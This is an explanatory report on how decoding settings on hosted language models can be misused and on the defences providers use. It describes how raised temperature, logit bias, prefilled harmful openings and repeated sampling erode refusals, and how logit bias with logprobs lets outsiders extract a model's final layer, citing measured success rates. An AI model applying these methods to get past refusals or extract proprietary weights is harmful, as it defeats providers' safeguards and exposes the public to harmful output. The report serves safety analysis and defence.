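# Protecting hosted language models against misuse of decoding parameters: the defences and how well they work

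## What are decoding parameters, and how can they be misused?

A decoding parameter is a setting that changes how a language model turns its scores for possible next words into text. The best known is temperature, which makes the output more or less random. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer hosted models, which run on the company's own machines and which customers use through a programming interface (an API). Many of these APIs accept decoding parameters along with the prompt. Customers get text back but never receive the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

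Providers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help in building a weapon. This training makes a refusal the most likely reply but doesn't guarantee one. Someone who controls the step that turns the model's scores into words can undo part of the training without changing the model. Some decoding settings also let outsiders work out facts that the provider keeps private. Providers and researchers have proposed defences that include removing the settings, checking the finished text, monitoring how accounts use the interface, and reserving risky access for vetted customers.

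### From scores to words

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters each by the estimate in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. Given the text so far, a model computes a list of a few thousand numbers (its hidden state) and multiplies that list by a large matrix. The result is one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With the two settings that act directly on the scores, it looks like this:

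$$P(i) = \frac{e^{(z_i + b_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + b_j)/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $b_i$ is any amount the user has added to it (normally zero), and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ with nothing added, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between scores, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and lowering it widens them. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and interfaces treat a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

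Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes an "unreliable tail" of tokens that make no sense as a continuation but still hold some probability, so plain sampling can produce incoherent or irrelevant text. Truncation removes this tail. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p based on the observation that most of the probability sits in a small group of tokens whose size varies between steps, from one to about a thousand, so no fixed $k$ suits every step.

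The software then picks one of the remaining tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit.

The order of these operations matters. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, first rules out any tokens the request forbids, then adds the user's bias and applies penalties for repetition. It then divides the scores by the temperature, truncates and draws a token.

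A vocabulary of two neutral tokens, A with a logit of 4 and B with a logit of 1, is enough to show the effects. At temperature 1, P(A) is $e^4/(e^4 + e^1)$, or about 0.953. Temperature 2 halves the logits to 2 and 0.5, and P(A) falls to about 0.818. A bias of −5 on A lowers its logit from 4 to −1, which makes B the more likely token.

| Settings | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
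| Temperature 2 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Temperature 1, bias of −5 on A | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Temperature 2, bias of −5 on A | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, top-p of 0.95 | 0.818 | 0.182 |

The last two rows show how temperature and top-p interact. At temperature 1, A alone reaches the 0.95 threshold, so top-p removes B. At temperature 2, A falls short of the threshold, so top-p keeps B at its full 18%. If a provider fixes top-p but lets users set the temperature, they can therefore still bring back tokens that top-p would have removed.

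This result depends on applying temperature before top-p, as vLLM does. Google Cloud's explanation of top-p suggests the reverse order, in which top-p selects the candidates and temperature then governs the choice among them. In that order, a top-p of 0.95 would remove B at every temperature, because A's probability is already 0.953 before temperature flattens the distribution. Two services can therefore behave differently with the same temperature and top-p settings.

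### The settings and their ordinary uses

People raise the temperature to get more varied output. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) mentions creative writing and a technique for reasoning problems in which a program samples several different solutions and combines their answers. Truncation makes this practical because it lets a user flatten the distribution without sampling the least likely tokens, which would produce nonsense.

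Logit bias, the $b_i$ in the formula, is an amount the user adds to the score of chosen tokens. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, it can range from −100, which in effect bans a token, to 100, which in effect makes the model select only that token. A developer sorting customer messages into two categories can use logit bias to ensure that the model always answers with one of the two labels.

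Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities, which some interfaces return alongside the text. According to OpenAI's page, users can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that customers can use such outputs for honest auditing, such as detecting that a provider has changed its model without telling anyone. Logprobs also reveal the differences between the original logits. In the two-token example, they are about −0.049 for A and −3.049 for B, and the difference, 3, is exactly the difference between the logits. By default, vLLM computes logprobs from the raw scores, before applying temperature or any bias.

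Prefill is text that the user supplies as the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic's newest models reject it. For earlier models, Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude’s response* recommended prefilling an opening curly bracket to make the model skip the introduction and output JSON data, and a character's name to keep a role-play on track.

Structured output gets the same kind of result by a different method. The user supplies a format, and at each step the software blocks every token that would break it. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of an email from a sales prospect, from which the model must extract the sender's name, address, plan of interest and whether they want a demonstration. Another program can then read the record without having to handle missing fields or stray sentences.

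Interfaces also offer smaller controls. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many providers. Its settings page, *Parameters*, includes min-p, which drops any token whose probability is less than a given fraction of the top token's. It also includes penalties that make tokens less likely once they have appeared, a seed for repeatable randomness, a maximum answer length, and stop sequences, which end the answer when a given string appears. Most of these exist for convenience or cost, but penalties alter the scores, and a defence that covers only temperature and logit bias does not restrict them.

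### Three kinds of misuse

The misuse most directly relevant to safety is weakening refusals. A model produces a refusal through the same decoding pipeline as any other text. Howard and colleagues explain that raising the temperature flattens the distribution, which moves probability from the refusal to other continuations, including ones in which the model complies. In their tests on seven models, sampling at the highest temperature preserved on average 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding. They also cite earlier research which found that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. If that is right, refusals are most vulnerable at the start of the reply, which would explain why settings other than temperature matter. A logit bias can make the tokens that a refusal needs less likely, a prefill can replace the opening where the refusal would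 have begun, and a strict output format may leave no room for a refusal.

A user can also infer hidden facts about the model. The model computes its logits by multiplying a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a fixed matrix. The logits can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the hidden state has entries, however long the vocabulary. Enough outputs reveal the number of entries, which indicates the model's size, and can reveal the matrix itself up to a mathematical transformation. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, estimated that the hidden state of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo has about 4,096 entries. None of the services they studied returned complete logits, but logit bias and a few logprobs together were enough to reconstruct them.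 Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces.

It is debatable how serious such leaks are. The recovered matrix is a small part of a model, and Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep the access, because it lets outsiders hold providers to account. But more than architecture can leak. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that were not asked about in the query.

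An attacker who wants to exhaust the provider's resources need not care what the model writes. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers requests that slow a service down or crash it. It also describes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up charges that the victim has to pay. Some settings add to the problem by making a single request take a lot of computation. The clearest example is structured output, because Anthropic has to compile each user's format into a grammar, and every optional field roughly doubles the size of part of that grammar. The company therefore allows at most 24 optional fields per request and stops any compilation after 180 seconds. OWASP lists the copying of models under the same heading, presumably because it and resource exhaustion both take many queries, and its advice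 includes restricting logit bias and logprobs.

The following chapters deal mainly with weakened refusals. They cover the inference of hidden facts only where it led providers to change what their interfaces accept, and they do not cover resource exhaustion.

### Where the defences act

Suppose a developer asks a hosted model for ten names for a new tea, with the temperature raised and a bias against the word "leaf". The request passes through these points:

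1. The provider identifies the account and decides whether it may use the model at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes two models with the same capabilities, one open to customers without special approval and the other only to organisations that have passed a verification programme. Approval tiers act here.
2. The interface checks the settings. It can accept them, ignore them, force them into a permitted range or reject the request. Fable 5.2 returns an error for any prefill and for some values of temperature, top-p and top-k, so the tea request might end at this point.
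3. The model reads the prompt and produces logits. Its own refusal training acts here, and only here, by giving high scores to the tokens of a refusal when the request looks harmful.
4. The serving software applies the bias, the temperature and the truncation, and draws a token. A token blacklist acts at this step, either by barring certain tokens or by protecting their scores from the user's changes. So do methods that look for a refusal under greedy decoding before they allow random sampling, such as the one Howard and colleagues propose. The model and the software then repeat steps 3 and 4 for every further token.
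5. An output classifier, a separate model or probe, judges the text as it appears or once it is complete, and can stop it from reaching the user. OpenAI's interface has an option that runs moderation on both the input and the output.
6. The provider records the request under the account. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable, anonymised identifier for each of their own users, so that it can detect people who break its rules. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for both models in its guide. Monitoring works on these records, and what it finds can change the decision at step 1 the next time the account sends a request.

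The user's settings take effect at step 4, after the model's refusal training has had its effect and before the output classifier checks the text. Output classifiers are appealing here largely because a harmful answer is the same text whether it came from a clever prompt or a raised temperature. The check at step 2, by contrast, can block a setting with certainty, but it can't take the user's intent into account, so the developer with the tea names loses the setting along with everyone else. Providers can also write exceptions into the pipeline. In Anthropic's structured output, for example, a refusal takes precedence over the format the user specified.

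A company that publishes its weights for download gives up nearly all of this control. Whoever runs the model with a program like vLLM controls every step of choosing tokens, can leave out any classifier the publisher recommends, and keeps the only logs, if there are any. The publisher cannot withdraw access from anyone who has already downloaded the weights. Refusal training is the only defence built into the weights, and it has to work under any decoding settings the user tries.

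Hosted providers have more ways to prevent misuse than developers of downloadable models, but this difference makes the evidence about hosted services harder to interpret. Researchers can vary every parameter freely only on a model they run themselves, and Howard and colleagues tested downloadable models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Such results measure a setting's effect without a provider's restrictions and checks. For a hosted service they are closer to a worst case, which those defences may or may not prevent.

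## How much do the settings weaken refusals?

Even at the highest temperature Howard and colleagues tested, models asked only once still refused most of the prompts they had refused before. Someone who asked ten times and kept the best answer would have got past the refusals far more often. In ten tries, the weakest model gave at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal to more than a third of the prompts it had refused before. All seven models were small, and there is much less evidence on large commercial models.

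### Refusals lost at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts from the public test sets JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. The test sets label 1,300 of these as prompts a model should refuse and the other 1,350 as prompts it should answer. The researchers first recorded each model's greedy answer to every prompt and used the refusals, between 1,107 and 1,313 per model, as that model's baseline. They then drew ten answers per prompt at each of three temperatures and counted how many of the baseline refusals remained.

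Averaged over models and test sets, 96.8% of refusals survived at temperature 1.0, 95.1% at 1.5 and 91.9% at 2.0. The results at 2.0 ranged from 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench down to 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model, on WildJailbreak.

The researchers used a majority vote of three classifier models to decide whether each answer was a refusal. A separate filter checked for garbled text, which they counted as neither a refusal nor a coherent non-refusal. Some of the missing 8.1% at temperature 2.0 is therefore garbled text. As a check, three of the researchers labelled 50 answers without seeing the classifiers' votes. The classifiers matched the human majority on 45 of them. In the other five, the classifiers labelled the answer a refusal and most of the humans did not, so the published figures may slightly undercount non-refusals.

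The risk looks larger for someone who can try repeatedly. The table shows the share of each model's baseline prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
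| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Temperature 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so the first column shows how exposed each model is without any unusual temperature. That exposure is two-thirds of the figure at 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B. A high temperature therefore causes most of the exposure in some models and adds only modestly to it in others.

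Testing only the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding also has a drawback, because it counts the refusals that random sampling removes but misses the greedy answers that sampling sometimes turns into refusals. In an appendix, Howard and colleagues score every prompt that the test sets mark for refusal, whether or not the model refused it under greedy decoding. On that measure, the refusal rate fell by only about 3 percentage points on average between greedy decoding and temperature 2.0. Gemma-4-12B refused 95% of the JailbreakBench prompts at both settings.

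Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 26% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts under greedy decoding and about 28% at temperature 2.0. For each of the seven models, the failure rate on that test set under greedy decoding was larger than the increase that high temperature added.

### From a lost refusal to a harmful answer

A non-refusal may not help a wrongdoer. The human labellers' guidelines counted any attempt to fulfil the request as a non-refusal, even one full of warnings, and an attempt can be vague or wrong.

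Howard and colleagues measured harmfulness mostly on prompts where the model's greedy answer was a harmless non-refusal. Between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples for these prompts at temperature 2.0 were harmful. This is reassuring about ordinary requests, but it leaves out the prompts that the models had refused, where harmful answers are most likely. The nearest thing to a measurement for refused prompts covers 31 prompts where the greedy refusal opened as if the model were about to help. Of 310 samples at temperature 2.0, 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. If these prompts were typical, most lost refusals would do no harm, but they are few and unusual.

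High temperature also changes how models refuse. For harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at temperature 1.0 to 47.3% at 2.0. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. In most of the remaining samples, the model still refused but used less familiar wording, such as saying that the request was illegal.

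A test that searches for stock refusal phrases would wrongly count many of these answers as compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an extreme case where a phrase search found at least one apparent success for every request. Some of those answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Attack success rates based on phrase lists therefore deserve less weight than rates from judges that assess the whole answer.

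Attackers are also limited because high temperatures can make a model's answers incoherent. Howard and colleagues found that, with Llama-3.1-8B's default truncation settings, 70.5% of its answers were garbled at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0. They had to switch to another truncation method to get readable text. The danger therefore depends on which combination of settings an interface allows.

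### Why the opening of an answer matters

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) present evidence that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call "shallow safety alignment". They compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training.

The trained models' refusals were highly uniform. The trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers forced the base models to begin their answers with a refusal phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A few opening words thus reproduced most of the effect of safety training, probably because base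 models have already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

A further test looked at each position in an answer separately. Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answer to the trained model and its base model, and at every token they compared the two models' probabilities for what should come next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

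$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here $P$ is the trained model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the base model's. The result is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. When the researchers prefilled the beginning of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the prefilled text grew longer.

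Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to training. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. Later in training, the model is rewarded for answers it produces itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow. Two later papers reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which training leaves the probabilities at later positions close to those of the base model.

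If this account is right, temperature weakens refusals in the first few sampled tokens, where a single unlikely token can turn a refusal into a helpful answer. Researchers have also shown that logit bias and structured output can weaken refusals.

Qi and colleagues inferred this link to random sampling from their other results, and their models are now old. Howard and colleagues provide more direct evidence from newer models. Of the 8,512 refusals their seven models gave under greedy decoding, only 31 opened as if complying and declined later, so refusals still come at the start. They also examined 91 harmful prompts for which Qwen2.5-7B's greedy answer opened with a refusal. At temperature 2.0, 57% of samples repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal, 19% opened with a different recognisable refusal, and 24% matched no known refusal opening.

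That last figure is about four times the 6.2% of samples that ended as coherent non-refusals in the larger set of harmful prompts. The opening is therefore the weak point of a refusal. The two sets of prompts differ, but the gap suggests that most answers without the usual opening still end up as refusals.

The model's internal state also carries information about the refusal before the answer starts. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Its score was at least 0.992 for all seven models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the activations already separate the requests a model would refuse from the rest, but random sampling sometimes produces an answer that doesn't match.

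### Asking again

Suppose that each try has a probability $q$ of slipping past the refusal and that the tries are independent. All $n$ tries then hold with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the probability of at least one slip is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.02$, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 tries and 64% after 50. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for this chance and checks it against data on repeated jailbreak attempts, including attempts on versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The data for individual prompts followed the formula. Those attacks worked through the text, images or audio sent to the model, so they are evidence about repetition, not about decoding settings.

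The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average $q$ for a whole collection gives the wrong answer. If 10% of prompts slip with probability 0.2 on each try and the rest never do, the average is still 0.02. But after 10 tries only 9% of prompts have slipped, compared with 18% if they all shared the same $q$. By 50 tries the figure levels off at 10%, because almost all the vulnerable prompts have already slipped and the others never will.

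Howard and colleagues' results show the same effect. At temperature 2.0, the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused produced a non-refusal with an average probability of 6.2% per try. If that probability had been the same for every prompt, about 47% of them would have produced a non-refusal within ten tries. They measured 25%, over a slightly wider set of prompts.

In practice few prompts have a $q$ of exactly zero, so the total keeps rising slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most of the models, the average success rate over prompts after $k$ tries, $S(k)$, followed a power law:

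$$-\log S(k) \approx a k^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the kind of attack. This curve approaches complete success far more slowly than the curve for any single prompt, because a minority of prompts have very small $q$ and take many tries to succeed. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which had no such minority. Every prompt succeeded within the number of tries allowed, so its success rate rose faster.

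Repeated tries of the same prompt may also not be independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that conditions on the provider's servers, such as rate limits, can make the answers resemble each other.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated requests many more times in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sending each of 313 undisguised harmful requests to each of five small models 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Ordinary rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which helps explain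 why $q$ varies so much.

The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes, so they also matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Olmo's low total implies that the judge made fewer mistakes than that on Olmo's answers, but its error rate may differ for other models. Even if the figures are accurate, 10,000 copies of the same harmful request would be easy to notice on a hosted service.

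### Everyday temperatures and larger models

Most users don't go above a temperature of 1.0, and the evidence that temperature increases compliance below that point is weak. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5–12% at temperature 0 to 13–24% at 1.0, depending on the model. Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%). Larsen suggests this may be because the answers were less coherent.

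Some of this instability has nothing to do with temperature. Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical answers for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, and the small group of self-harm requests was the most stable. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two tries to get a first compliant answer, but this covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and prompt in which at least one answer complied, and the others would be much harder.

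Broadwater tested models on about 90 prompts covering 18 categories of risk. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, failure rates stayed roughly level for OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o and two small open models. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, fell from about 8% to 3%. That fall is not clearly an improvement in safety, because Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure and 6.1% of the model's answers at temperature 0 were gibberish.

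These flat results are compatible with the losses Howard and colleagues found. Larsen and Broadwater counted outcomes over all their harmful prompts, so refusals gained on some prompts could offset refusals lost on others. Neither tested temperatures above 1.0, where the losses were greatest. Together the studies suggest that ordinary temperatures mainly make a model less consistent, while higher ones markedly weaken its refusals.

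It isn't known whether this holds for the strongest current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Angell and colleagues left out reasoning models because of the cost, and Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the five models they list as having a reasoning mode. A model that reasons first might correct a bad opening before the user sees anything, or it might have more opportunities to go wrong. Outsiders can't test this on OpenAI's reasoning models by varying the settings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, cites Microsoft documentation that lists temperature, top-p, logprobs and logit bias as unsupported in those models. Requests to set the temperature through OpenAI's own interface return an error.

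## What happens when providers remove or restrict the settings?

A provider that stops accepting a setting ends all the misuse and legitimate use that depends on it. By late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had withdrawn temperature and top-p from some of their newest models, and Google and Anthropic had also withdrawn prefill. How much safer this made the models is hard to judge, because the companies' guides to the changes don't include refusal rates from before and after. The security case for restricting settings is clearest with logit bias and logprobs, which researchers used in 2024 to extract hidden facts from commercial models.

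### The 2024 leaks and the proposed fixes

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found the exact size of each model's hidden state, which OpenAI confirmed, at costs ranging from $1 for ada to $800 for one version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that extracting that version's whole final matrix would cost about $8,000, but didn't attempt it, to protect the weights. Their method and that of Finlayson and colleagues both depended on logit bias, and logprobs made both much cheaper.

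The mildest fix would be to forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request while allowing each on its own. OpenAI set a precedent in 2023 when it stopped accepting logprobs together with an option that repeated the prompt in the output. Carlini and colleagues' calculations imply that forbidding logit bias with logprobs would make their attack ten times as expensive. It wouldn't prevent the attack, because logit bias alone reveals the same information more slowly.

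Removing logprobs altogether has the same weakness. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the full range of possible outputs would cost about $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without them. OpenAI seemed to them to be relying on this difference, which they thought was weak protection because attackers pay most of the cost only once. After someone publishes the map, anyone can reconstruct further outputs far more cheaply.

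Removing logit bias would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs from an interface without it, though Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k might leak the same information over many queries. Both groups also noted that removing logit bias would disadvantage developers, who use it to block unwanted words, keep output in a required form and imitate the effect of further training. A provider could preserve some of these uses by replacing the setting with a list of banned tokens.

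A provider can also leave the interface unchanged and add random noise to the logits. Enough noise would stop the attack, according to Carlini and colleagues, but it could make the model less useful, and they ran only preliminary experiments. They also showed how to disguise a model's size by adding noise-filled dummy entries to the hidden state, which could make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 entries instead of 768. Finlayson and colleagues instead suggest model designs whose outputs can vary in as many directions as the vocabulary has tokens. Such a design would stop the leak completely, but the provider would have to train a new model.

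The changes that OpenAI and Google made to their interfaces blocked the attack or made it more expensive.

Finlayson and colleagues doubted that any change was necessary, because knowing the size of the hidden state doesn't let a competitor copy the model, and the same access allows outside checks. An auditor with complete outputs can tell a full retraining from a smaller change, such as new hidden instructions in front of every prompt. They can also catch a company that sells access to a downloadable model whose licence forbids commercial use. In a test on Pythia-70M, a small public model, the method distinguished versions saved at successive points in training.

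Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical harm from the theft of one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the others. They worried that outsiders could take exact parameters from a commercial model at all. How much usefulness a provider should give up therefore depends mostly on whether later attacks will extract more of the model, and in 2024 neither group had evidence that they would.

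### What the newest models accept

Anthropic tightened its rules in steps. Its *Release Notes* for August 2025 record that Claude Opus 4.1 accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both in one request. Anthropic ended prefill with the Claude 4.6 models. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also offers Anthropic's models. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1. For the next version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 0.99 as the only permitted top-p and doesn't allow it in the same request as a temperature. Neither model supports top-k. The permitted values barely alter the model's own probabilities. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

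Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's Gemini models ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and return an error for a prefill. Google says future generations will reject the three settings instead of ignoring them.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from their requests unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so their users can't use the three settings. Users of three other models in the family can still use them by turning reasoning off. Outsiders can therefore still test whether temperature weakens refusals in a current commercial model, but only with its reasoning disabled. The guide's list of unsupported settings doesn't mention logit bias.

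| Models | Sampling settings | Prefill | Structured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Temperature, top-p and top-k ignored | Error | Available |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Temperature, top-p and logprobs unsupported | Not mentioned in the guide | Available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature, top-p and logprobs only with reasoning off | Not mentioned in the guide | Available |
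| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Error for some values of temperature, top-p and top-k | Error | Available, with one exception |

The exception in the last row applies to organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Moonshot, a Chinese company, takes a narrower approach and fixes the temperature on some of its Kimi models.

The companies don't present these changes as security measures. Google's and OpenAI's guides and Anthropic's migration guide give no reason for withdrawing the sampling settings. The only change that any of the companies explains is the removal of prefill. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. Anthropic includes avoiding unnecessary refusals among these tasks, because Claude is now much better at refusing only when it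 should. The company therefore acknowledges that prefill affected refusals, but it doesn't cite misuse as a reason for ending it.

### How much protection to expect

Tests by Howard and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much restricting temperature would help. For each of seven models, they took prompts the model had refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each. At temperature 2.0, an average of 23.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal, compared with 11.4% at 1.0. A provider that fixed the temperature at 1.0 would therefore have removed about half of this exposure. The other half comes from ordinary random sampling, which continues even when users can't change the temperature. The figures for a large hosted model could be quite different.

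A temperature fixed at 1.0 also rules out greedy decoding, under which all of those refusals would by definition have held. A cautious developer therefore loses the best tool for making the model treat the same request the same way every time. Google advises such developers to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing directions they give the model. That may make answers more consistent, but the software still draws tokens at random.

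Ending prefill probably does more, because the model then always writes its own first tokens, which usually determine whether it refuses. Users can still put the same words in the prompt, as Anthropic recommends for resuming an interrupted answer, but the model then reads them as part of a request and can refuse. How much this helps with current models is unknown, since Qi and colleagues tested prefill only on older ones.

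### Rejecting, ignoring and clamping

A provider that doesn't want to use a requested value can return an error, ignore the value, or change it to the nearest permitted one (clamping).

Returning an error is the most transparent way to reject a setting, since developers find out immediately that it no longer works, but it also breaks software. Drupal, a program for building websites, can connect to many AI services. In *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, a Drupal user, lbesenyei, reported that requests failed even when the person making them hadn't specified any values. The proposed fix was for Drupal to stop sending one of the settings to Claude models.

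If the provider ignores the value instead, old programs keep running, but without warning developers that anything has changed. A developer who asks for temperature 0 gets ordinary random sampling. Companies that pass requests on to a provider can also ignore settings themselves. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as ignored for that model. A safety researcher who compared refusals at several temperatures on such a model would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that its refusals withstand high temperatures.

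None of the three companies' guides describes clamping, although it would preserve more legitimate uses. With a cap of 1 in the two-token example from the first chapter, a request for temperature 2 would leave token B at 4.7% instead of raising it to 18.2%, and developers could still choose any lower temperature. But clamping has the same drawback as ignoring the setting, unless the provider reports the value it used.

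Clamping suits temperature because higher values make refusals more likely to fail. It works poorly against leaks through logit bias. Carlini and colleagues analysed an interface much stricter than any they expected a company to build, which allowed only two bias values and returned a single logprob in each reply. They could still recover the logits, though less precisely and with four times as many queries.

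### Checking the settings on the server

All of these checks have to run on a computer that the user doesn't control. If an app only hides the temperature slider, anyone who extracts the app's access key can send their own requests with any value the provider accepts. This matters to a company that builds a phone app on a hosted model and wants tighter limits for its customers than the provider sets.

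Such a company can send every request through its own server, which keeps the key secret and lets the server fix the settings. The drawback is that all the traffic then passes through that server, once on the way in and once on the way out. Zhao, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynaseal*, propose a way to avoid the detour:

1. The app asks the company's server for permission to make a request.
2. The server issues a temporary key that contains the name of the permitted model and the maximum length of the answer. It signs the key with a secret that it shares with the provider.
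3. The app sends its request and the key straight to the provider.
4. The provider checks the signature, enforces the limits written in the key and returns the answer to the app.
5. The provider notifies the company's server of the answer.

If a customer edits the limits, the signature becomes invalid. Each key expires quickly, such as after one second, so a stolen key is soon useless. The same signed record could also include a fixed temperature or a ban on logit bias, though Zhao and colleagues name only the model and the length limit.

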